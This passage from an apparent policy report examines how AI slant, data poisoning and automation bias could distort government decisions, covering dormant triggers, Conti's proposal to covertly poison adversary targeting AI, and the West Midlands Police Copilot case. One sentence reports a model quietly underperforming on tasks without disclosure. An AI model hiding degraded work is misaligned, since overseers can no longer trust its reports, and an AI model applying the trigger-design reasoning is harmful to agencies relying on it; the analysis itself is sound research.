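A model can be slanted without an outside attack if its developer or its training text favours one side. The share of answers advancing the Chinese government's narrative rose over successive Qwen models, as the previous section described. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reported that models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. The evaluation covered only Chinese narratives, so it could not have found a slant towards the US government's positions.

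In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws more often when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The rate rose from the usual 19% to 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the programming task. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the extra flaws were a side effect of training it to follow Chinese political rules. Users would get worse code on certain subjects, with no visible sign of politics in it.

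American models can carry a foreign government's slant too. For a 2026 paper in *Nature*, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English about China's leaders and institutions. The answers in Chinese were more positive. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

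Waight and colleagues tested whether state media could cause such a difference by giving an open model additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media. Their companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports that after 6,400 documents of scripted state news, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in about 80% of direct comparisons on questions asked in Chinese. The figure would have been around 50% if the training had made no difference. The experiment supports a causal link in the open model, but the commercial models' training data is secret, so the explanation for their answers is less certain.

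The researchers tested the commercial models in 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, co-author Solomon Messing found that newer models completed phrases from state media substantially more often than the older ones. The follow-up measured memorisation and does not show that the newer models' answers about the Chinese government are more favourable.

There is less evidence on whether American models favour the United States. Stray and colleagues collected approval ratings, which showed that most of the American models they tested leaned towards liberals on domestic questions of value. An agency would need a different test for foreign policy, such as asking models to assess similar actions by American and Chinese forces and checking both sets of answers against the facts.

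A model's own conduct can also lower the quality of its work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had performed worse on some tasks without disclosing it.

### Dormant corruption

Dormant corruption is potentially the hardest kind to find, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Suppose that a trigger appears in a fraction q of the situations that testers might choose. If they run n independent tests, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

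(1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger appears once in every 1,000 situations, the chance of missing it in 5,000 tests is less than 1%. If it appears once in every 10,000, the chance is about 61%. If it occurs only in wartime and the tests contain only peacetime data, the chance is 100%, however many tests the agency runs. Even when the trigger does appear, the testers must recognise the resulting output as wrong.

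Hershkovitz's example of a signal environment that exists only in war fits the last case. Military exercises that recreate wartime conditions might help, but an approximate copy may not be enough. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that were similar to their triggers but not identical, the models mostly behaved normally.

An attacker has to predict the trigger, which is hard because poisoning may take place years before a crisis, when nobody knows which places, units or signals will matter. A narrow trigger may never occur, while a broad one, such as the name of a large country, would appear in routine work and could expose the corruption early. A state that plans to start a war can choose where and when, so it might be able to make the trigger appear. Some features of a future conflict, such as the names of major bases, are also easy to predict, but they would come up in peacetime planning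 too, so the attacker would still have to trade reliability against secrecy.

Frequent replacement of models is another obstacle for attackers. Corrupting this year's model achieves nothing if the agency has switched to another by the time the crisis begins. But a poisoned document can stay on the web or in an agency's archive for years, and the developers of later models may collect it again. An agency may also keep a specialised model for longer than the public keeps a chatbot. Even so, each new model has different filters and training, and an outside attacker may be unable to check whether the corruption has survived.

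Further training may also weaken the effect. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, the trigger gradually became less reliable over at least 1,700 more steps of training on clean text. The rate of decline depended on how the poisoned data had originally been mixed in. The brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' models, which did not depend on a trigger, also faded after fine-tuning.

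Dormant behaviour may not fade with later training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which triggers that made models produce gibberish survived later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues from the same year, in which dormant behaviour was more likely to persist in larger models, although the researchers had not introduced it during pre-training. The behaviour may persist because clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct the response to it. Souly and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and say they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic later training.

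These objections apply most strongly to a foreign attacker who can only put material on the public web, and less to an insider or supplier who knows which model an agency uses, how it will be fine-tuned and when it will next be replaced. In public experiments so far, chosen words or phrases have triggered the dormant corruption. None of those described here used a complex real-world trigger, such as a wartime signal environment, in a working government system.

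CrowdStrike's study is a partial real-world parallel. DeepSeek-R1, a model already in use, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained a particular political detail. A general coding test would not have revealed this. However, the effect was a moderate change in error rates, not a sudden failure. CrowdStrike found it because its researchers thought to test politically sensitive subjects.

### Who might poison a model, and why

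There is more public evidence of intent for Russia than for any other state. DFRLab considers the Pravda network "almost certainly" an attempt to shape language models' answers. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials in January 2025 that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His statement is better evidence of ambition than of success, because he had an interest in making the project sound effective and, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* warns, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

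China's influence on models may be partly a by-product of its control over the domestic press, which began long before chatbots existed. State media now makes up part of the Chinese text from which models learn. Waight and colleagues argue that this gives governments a new reason to control the media, since their message could reach people who never read a state newspaper. Some operations are covert. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, distributes state media under other names. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved only empty versions of the Glassbridge news pages it checked. But Llama could reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost word for word, along with phone numbers from announcements linked to the Glassbridge firms. Paid publicity can evidently enter a model in the same way as propaganda.

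Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States covertly use data poisoning to corrupt the AI that adversaries use for reconnaissance and targeting. He argues that the president could authorise this as covert action, which requires a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress. The article gives Conti's personal view and does not show that the US government has adopted the idea.

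Conti's aim is to make an adversary's systems more likely to misidentify things and to reduce commanders' confidence in them, so that commanders hesitate or return to slower methods. Conti does not expect the systems to fail completely. An attack could therefore succeed partly through suspicion, even if it corrupted few outputs. Conti also proposes that any trigger should work only in clearly defined military situations, to limit harm to civilians. This restriction would also make the corruption harder to find in peacetime tests.

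The proposal has risks, some of which Conti acknowledges. Adversaries could retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because its military uses open, commercial and foreign data. If an adversary kept using a corrupted weapon and it killed civilians, the adversary could blame the United States. A corrupted targeting system could mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, and the attacker would have little control over when that happened.

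In OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must*, the cyber intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello argues that poisoning suits governments that want to avoid open conflict because it is cheap, scalable and difficult to attribute. The article's examples, such as a security analyst who receives false threat reports, are hypothetical. The experiments above suggest that cheap attempts are unreliable, since filters remove much of the poisoned material and later training can weaken the effect of what remains.

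### Whether poisoning has changed an official decision

There is no publicly confirmed case of deliberate data poisoning changing an official decision. Researchers have shown that hostile websites affect some answers from public chatbots, but not that any of those answers influenced a government decision. A false AI output almost led to a military operation to board the Chinese ship, but nothing in the public account suggests that anyone planted the error.

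Ginsberg acknowledges in Breaking Defense that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoning in its own systems. An agency that found poisoning would have good reasons to keep it secret, such as not letting the attacker know it had worked, and one that missed it might record the result as an ordinary mistake. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred. However, the claim that poisoning is already changing government decisions is extrapolated from laboratory models and public chatbots.

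## When people follow a wrong output

A corrupted output from a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. In the Chinese ship case, one analyst passed on a chatbot's error and other officials stopped it.

Automation bias, or following a machine's wrong advice, can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. A bank investigator makes an error of commission by reporting an innocent customer because the software flagged a payment, and an error of omission by never looking at a fraudulent payment that the software passed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

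Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles failed and three people died. They attribute the accidents partly to crews being used to relying on the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example of aversion. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Such accidents have several causes and do not show how often people follow wrong advice, so researchers have turned to experiments.

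### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape.

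After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. The five harder rounds hid one of the three features completely. After answering, participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In the ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

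The researchers counted an instance of automation bias each time a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, because participants had no way to check the advice in the harder ones.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds analysed, with right or wrong AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
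| Followed wrong advice, as a predicted share of the rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The software chose at random whether the advice would be right, so the AI was wrong in about half of the rounds. In those rounds the rates are about twice as high, at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures come from a logistic regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are wide, at 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

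The finding that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds needs more caution. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions used AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The study analysed 516, which suggests that it included rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The 45% figure is therefore weak support for their conclusion that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

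### From percentages to decisions

Suppose an agency's system produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. If the staff behaved like the cadets, they would act on about 17 of the wrong outputs (200 × 0.083). If they behaved like the public, they would act on about 36 (200 × 0.182). The 3.9% and 9.0% rates don't apply here because they also count rounds with correct advice, so they would give totals that are too low (8 and 18).

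The true numbers could well be higher. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while the system in this example is wrong 2% of the time, and people tend to check a reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Participants in the experiment also had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In an office, people often see the software's ranking or summary first, so they may never form a separate view.

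The experiment also leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Seeing the AI give the same answer may have made them more confident in it. This matters if analysts and models learn from the same sources, as Hershkovitz warns. But professionals usually have more than ten seconds, and more reason to be careful than someone taking a survey.

Distrust also causes errors. If the agency's staff replaced 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs with wrong answers of their own, they would add 98 errors, far more than the 17 or 36 they would make by following wrong outputs. An agency that responds to a poisoning scare by telling everyone to doubt the software could therefore make worse decisions.

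### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, averaging 77% in practice compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. About 45% of the cadets invited volunteered, for a small amount of course credit. The regression adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but neither had a significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice, so the difference between the groups remains largely unexplained.

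Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and in most workplaces it would be, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A system that passed its tests and was later corrupted would present the same problem, because careful users would keep trusting it on the basis of those tests.

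The 702 members of the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults in the United States, six of its allies, China and Russia. That study examined how often people changed their answers after AI advice, and how this varied with their knowledge and use of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

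These rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure automation bias directly. The results for the top of the scale also come from few people. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A short course in AI might move a complete beginner towards the most trusting group, although the study did not test training.

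Confidence in the task had a clearer effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Someone new to a job or working on an unfamiliar country may therefore be more likely to defer to the software.

### Errors that are hard to see

The West Point results probably understate the effect of a subtle skew. In the easier rounds, the AI's mistake plainly contradicted something on the screen, and a participant could find it by looking at the wing tips again. A summary that leaves out one side's caveats, or a risk score that is three points too low for one group of applicants, doesn't contradict anything on the screen.

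In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, which is hard to check in a few seconds. They then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. The 32.7% covers only disagreements, so it is not directly comparable with the 8.3% and 18.2% from the aircraft test. Interacting with the AI also made participants' own judgements more biased, so the effect went beyond the answers they copied.

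Slanted text can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to suggest ways of continuing their sentences that favored either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

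Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestions and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so accepted suggestions don't fully explain the effect. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

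Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with their view, compared with 30% when it disagreed. Human review may therefore be weakest against a skew that matches what staff already believe. They would correct more of the outputs that contradict their assumptions than of those that confirm them, so the review itself could add to the skew.

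Later work has mostly supported this finding. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment published in *Science Advances* in which biased suggestions changed people's attitudes on subjects such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Their attitudes changed even when they were warned beforehand, and telling them afterwards did not reverse the change.

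But people do not absorb everything an assistant suggests. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a paper on gender bias in students' writing, cites work by Baumler and Daumé III in which stories kept their stereotypes even when the AI suggested words that went against them. It also cites a 2023 study in German that found no significant gender bias in an assistant's suggestions or the students' text. The students' text probably showed no such bias because the assistant had none to pass on.

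### Slanted advice on a budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a task closer to a government decision. They asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and did not tell participants.

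After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The conversations typically took about five messages. In a $100 million budget, each change would move between $5 million and $7 million.

The liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness, so a fact-checker might find nothing false in either conversation.

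In a separate task about obscure political topics, the effects were less consistent. Neither party's supporters favoured liberal-backed policies more after talking to the liberal chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, possibly because the neutral one also moved people in that direction. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so the changes may not have lasted.

About 54% of the participants who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and they moved towards its position about as much as the others did. The researchers caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more about AI seemed less affected, but only in parts of the experiment. However, in a study that Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions, and those with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance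 but judged it less accurately.

In both experiments the slant was deliberate and strong. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Accidental slants are usually milder, but they occur in routine work. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined four older models' summaries of Amazon electronics reviews. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the summaries turned a positive review neutral, while less than 3% turned a neutral one positive. The models tended to play down praise, but the study did not test whether this changed what anyone bought.

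### A flawed assistant that still helped

A flawed tool can still be better than the alternative. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One group used a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used an older, weaker model that did not give forecasts.

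Average error was lower in both GPT-4 Turbo groups than in the control group, by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the flawed one. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have helped people think, even when the model's own forecasts were poor. If so, a corrupted output does not always lead to a worse decision, because the person may use the tool for more than its final answer.

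The result depends partly on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price and guessed far too low. The flawed assistant pushed people towards much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. With that question excluded, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, so the flawed assistant still helped individuals.

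The flawed assistant had a different effect on combined forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues also took the median forecast in each group, a common way of combining many people's judgements. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts of the people with the flawed assistant had an average error of 0.28 on the study's scale, compared with 0.15 for the control group. The assistant's skew probably explains the difference. When the researchers asked it for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%. Individuals in the control group made larger errors on average, but these probably cancelled out better because they went in different directions. When an agency combines the views of several analysts, their errors could cancel out less if they all consult the same skewed system.

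The control group also had an AI model, though a weak one, so the experiment does not show whether the flawed assistant was better than no AI at all. Schoenegger and colleagues thought it unlikely that the assistants made people perform worse than they would have alone, but did not test this.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Governments often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an output before it takes effect. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training so that these people understand a system's limits and are less prone to automation bias. The number of wrong outputs that people act on can be written as:

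wrong outputs acted on = N × e × f

Here N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong, and f is the share of wrong outputs that people follow. Human review works by lowering f. At the public's rate of 18.2%, review would stop more than four-fifths of the wrong outputs. A second reviewer with the same rate would reduce the 36 errors in the earlier example to about 7 (200 × 0.182²), but only if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. If both read the same skewed summary, the second might catch very few of the errors the first missed.

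The value of f also depends on whether the reviewer can check the answer. An officer whose only information about an object in a satellite image is a classifier's label may have to accept almost every label. Following a usually accurate system can be the most reasonable choice available, so this need not be automation bias in the sense of relying on a system too much. A second source would help in that case, but better training would not help much. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's standard procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures and not with the operator.

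Some indirect evidence suggests that time pressure makes people rely on AI more. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with a hidden feature and always came last, so the study cannot isolate the effect of haste. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's slant moved the opinions in quickly written posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. However, participants chose their own pace, and those who hurried may have cared less about the subject. Neither experiment reproduced the situation of a commander with seconds to choose from a list of targets, but both give reason to expect that such a commander would check the AI's output less.

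Even careful reviewers cannot correct an output they never receive. The West Point experiment did not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Requarth describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with the software. Omission may be the greater problem in systems that sort cases into queues.

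How an agency designs the review can make a difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 literature review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question outputs and verify them independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An agency could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's, as the aircraft test did, and give them some cases that the software has rated as safe. Both measures take staff time, so an agency that bought the software to save time may be reluctant to adopt them.

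## Intelligence assessments

An intelligence assessment is a judgement about something its readers cannot observe for themselves, such as whether a country is preparing to attack its neighbour. Analysts normally state how likely the event is, how confident they are in the basis for that estimate, and which sources they used. Governments rely on assessments when they impose sanctions, move troops or warn their citizens, and armed forces use them to update databases of possible targets.

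US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The directive assigns a probability range to each expression of likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 80%, and "very likely" 80% to 95%.

Confidence is separate from likelihood. Two assessments may both put the chance of an attack at 70%, one based on intercepted orders and satellite photographs and the other on a single informant. Analysts would have more confidence in the first. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

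ODNI also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including possible bias or deliberate deception, and to separate information from assumptions. They must consider plausible alternatives and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. These rules make an argument easier to check, but a draft could follow all of them and still rely on a false document.

### Where a skew could enter

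AI can help at almost every step between the raw reports and the finished assessment, starting with the choice of what to read. In a hypothetical example, an agency holds 100 reports about a possible attack, 50 suggesting that it is coming and 50 that it is not. The agency's software passes on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, so the analyst receives 40 reports that point to an attack and 30 that point away from one. Every report is genuine, but the evidence now seems to point towards an attack, even though the full set is evenly balanced. The directive tells analysts to consider contrary information, but they can consider only the reports they receive.

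A translation tool could regularly turn a foreign general's "we may advance" into "we will advance". An analyst who does not read the language would have no reason to question the translation, and one who does might check only a few passages. The CIA's 300 AI projects included work on translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

Summaries can be skewed by omission, as the earlier experiment with company reports showed. An intelligence summary might leave out, for example, that a source heard a claim second-hand or had a reason to lie. A rumour can then look like an established fact, even if the summary repeats the claim accurately.

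Analysts may also ask a model for possible explanations of what they see. If the model regularly fails to suggest a routine exercise as an explanation for troop movements, analysts may never look for evidence of one. A careful review of the evidence for each explanation the model suggested would not reveal that one was missing.

Changing "roughly even chance" to "likely" in a draft could raise a reader's estimate from about 50% to as much as 80%. This skew is probably the easiest to catch, because the analyst can compare the wording with the sources. Skews introduced when selecting or translating sources are harder to find, because they change the material the analyst would use for comparison.

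The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would help write drafts and check them. The check could find a missing source description or a likelihood term that the directive does not allow, but it would be less likely to find a false claim with a properly formatted source. A model that checks its own draft may also miss errors for the same reasons it made them.

### The CIA's plans and a warning from its journal

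The CIA has announced its first AI-generated report. Defense One's account of the announcement does not mention the report's subject, its accuracy or how anyone checked it, so the announcement is evidence that the CIA is willing to generate reports with AI, but not of how well this works. Semafor notes that the CIA and Britain's MI6 had both been using AI in intelligence since at least 2024, so the new step was to automate a whole report.

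CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026) that the agency could not wait for "a risk-free approach" to new technology, but that "only people can decide which path to follow". Buying a new system for the whole agency used to take up to two years, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. The shorter timeline could leave less time to test a model for skew on a particular subject, but it could also let the agency replace a faulty model sooner.

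Ellis, the deputy director, also wants to buy AI from several companies, which he says would prevent any one of them from restricting how the CIA uses it. Using several suppliers could also limit the damage from one corrupted model, as long as the analysts on a given question use different models and those models do not make the same mistakes.

In June 2026 a researcher at the US government's National Intelligence University published a more cautious view in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The researcher argues that earlier technology mostly changed the inputs to analysis, by supplying more data or processing it faster, while people still did the reasoning. A language model can propose hypotheses and arguments, something like a co-author, and may influence how analysts frame a problem before they reach a conclusion.

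The article warns that fluent, well-organised text can seem to reflect an understanding that is not there, and that analysts may converge on the most common interpretation when the standards call for considering dissenting ones. Junior analysts might also learn less if they consult a model instead of a mentor, and busy analysts might accept a draft without much thought.

The article presents no new experiment, but some of its concerns fit the earlier experiments with writing and forecasting assistants. Its concern about mentoring is plausible but has less evidence.

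The article recommends that agencies label AI's contributions and describe the prompts used, protect dissent and alternative analysis, and use several models alongside human judgement. It also calls for training in AI's limitations and for audits of cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. Labelling takes little effort and would show reviewers where to look. Correlated errors would limit the benefit of using several models.

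### False corroboration

Analysts become more confident in a claim when a second source supports it. This is reasonable if the sources are independent, and Bayes' rule shows how much the second one should add:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

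Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a missile site is active, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Two reports then state that it is active. The analyst judges that each report is four times as likely to appear if the site is active as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the new odds are:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

Odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. But if both reports repeat the same source, the second adds nothing, and the odds are only 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. The directive's term for that is "roughly even chance". An analyst who reads both reports correctly but misses the shared source would instead arrive at 80%, the boundary between "likely" and "very likely".

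The 50% figure is also correct only if the shared source still has a likelihood ratio of 4 after any contamination. If an adversary planted the claim and would have done so whether or not the site was active, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 20%. An analyst who notices that the reports share a source, but not that the source is contaminated, would still overestimate the probability by 30 percentage points.

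Two reports can also be partly independent. Suppose each source would call an active site active 80% of the time and an inactive site active 20% of the time, which again gives a ratio of four. If the second source copies the first source's report half the time and otherwise judges independently, its agreement with the first has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Together, the two reports then support a probability of 60%. The error grows with extra copies, and counting three copies of one report as independent would raise the original 20% to 94%.

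Circular reporting of this kind existed long before AI, but AI could make it more common and harder to detect. A network such as Pravda can publish one claim on many websites. A model that summarises or translates those pages may reword them, removing the identical phrases that would have revealed the copying. Two analysts who consult the same model may also believe they reached the same view independently. If one agency publishes a judgement based on the model's answer, another agency's software may later retrieve it as new evidence.

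The usual defence is to trace each claim to its origin. *Show Your Work*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, explains that a separate ODNI directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite "the most original source" that has the information in a usable form. Analysts can do this for retrieved documents if the software keeps a link to each one, but rarely for what a model learned in training.

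Too much suspicion can also lead to errors. If the two reports about the missile site are independent, an analyst who treats them as copies will put the probability at 50% when it should be 80%, and may fail to give a warning that the evidence justified.

### The West Midlands Police case

One of the best-documented cases of false AI output in an official threat assessment involves West Midlands Police, an English force. In autumn 2025, the force assessed the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police and other bodies, that Maccabi fans should not attend. The decision caused a national controversy and led to several inquiries.

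| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager searches with Microsoft Copilot for Maccabi's last match in the UK and emails the result to the commander planning the operation |
| 17 September | The manager includes the result in a briefing to senior officers |
| 1 October | The force speaks to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
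| 10 October | The officer in overall command sends the advisory group a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The advisory group decides to exclude Maccabi's fans |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that includes a match that never took place |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without the visiting fans |

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, sent his preliminary findings to the home secretary in a letter dated 14 January 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. He listed eight inaccuracies in the written report of 24 October. One was the statement that Maccabi had played West Ham United in November 2023, a match that never took place. Someone from the force told inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

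The other seven inaccuracies concerned Amsterdam, and all of them made the disorder sound worse or the Maccabi fans more threatening. The report stated that these fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had been thrown into a canal. The report also stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

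Cooke attributed this skew mainly to people. His central finding was that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism had contributed. He also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and the officer in charge of intelligence had not helped to prepare the report. The force therefore had not properly validated everything it relied on.

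The timing limits how far the invented match could explain the decision. The advisory group excluded the fans on 16 October, eight days before it considered the written report. The false match was already in the force's own planning by then, as Craig Guildford (2026), chief constable at the time, told MPs in a letter of 15 January. But nothing in the inquiries suggests that the match was an important reason for the ban.

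*Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, goes further than Cooke's letter on the role of AI. It cites confidential evidence indicating that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot. Some of the AI-derived information was in the letter of 10 October, before the ban. Cooke had found that the force's oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat that letter's inaccuracies, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

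AI may therefore have contributed to the original decision, but the public evidence does not show how much. The committee did not publish Copilot's answers about Amsterdam. Without those answers and the officers' questions, outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot introduced the slant or the questions already contained it.

The Home Affairs Committee also concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence", and that the advisory group had not challenged the police enough on events that were a matter of public record. The use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised. Guildford told the MPs on 6 January that his force did not use AI, and learned otherwise three days later. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it but criticised his "lack of professional curiosity".

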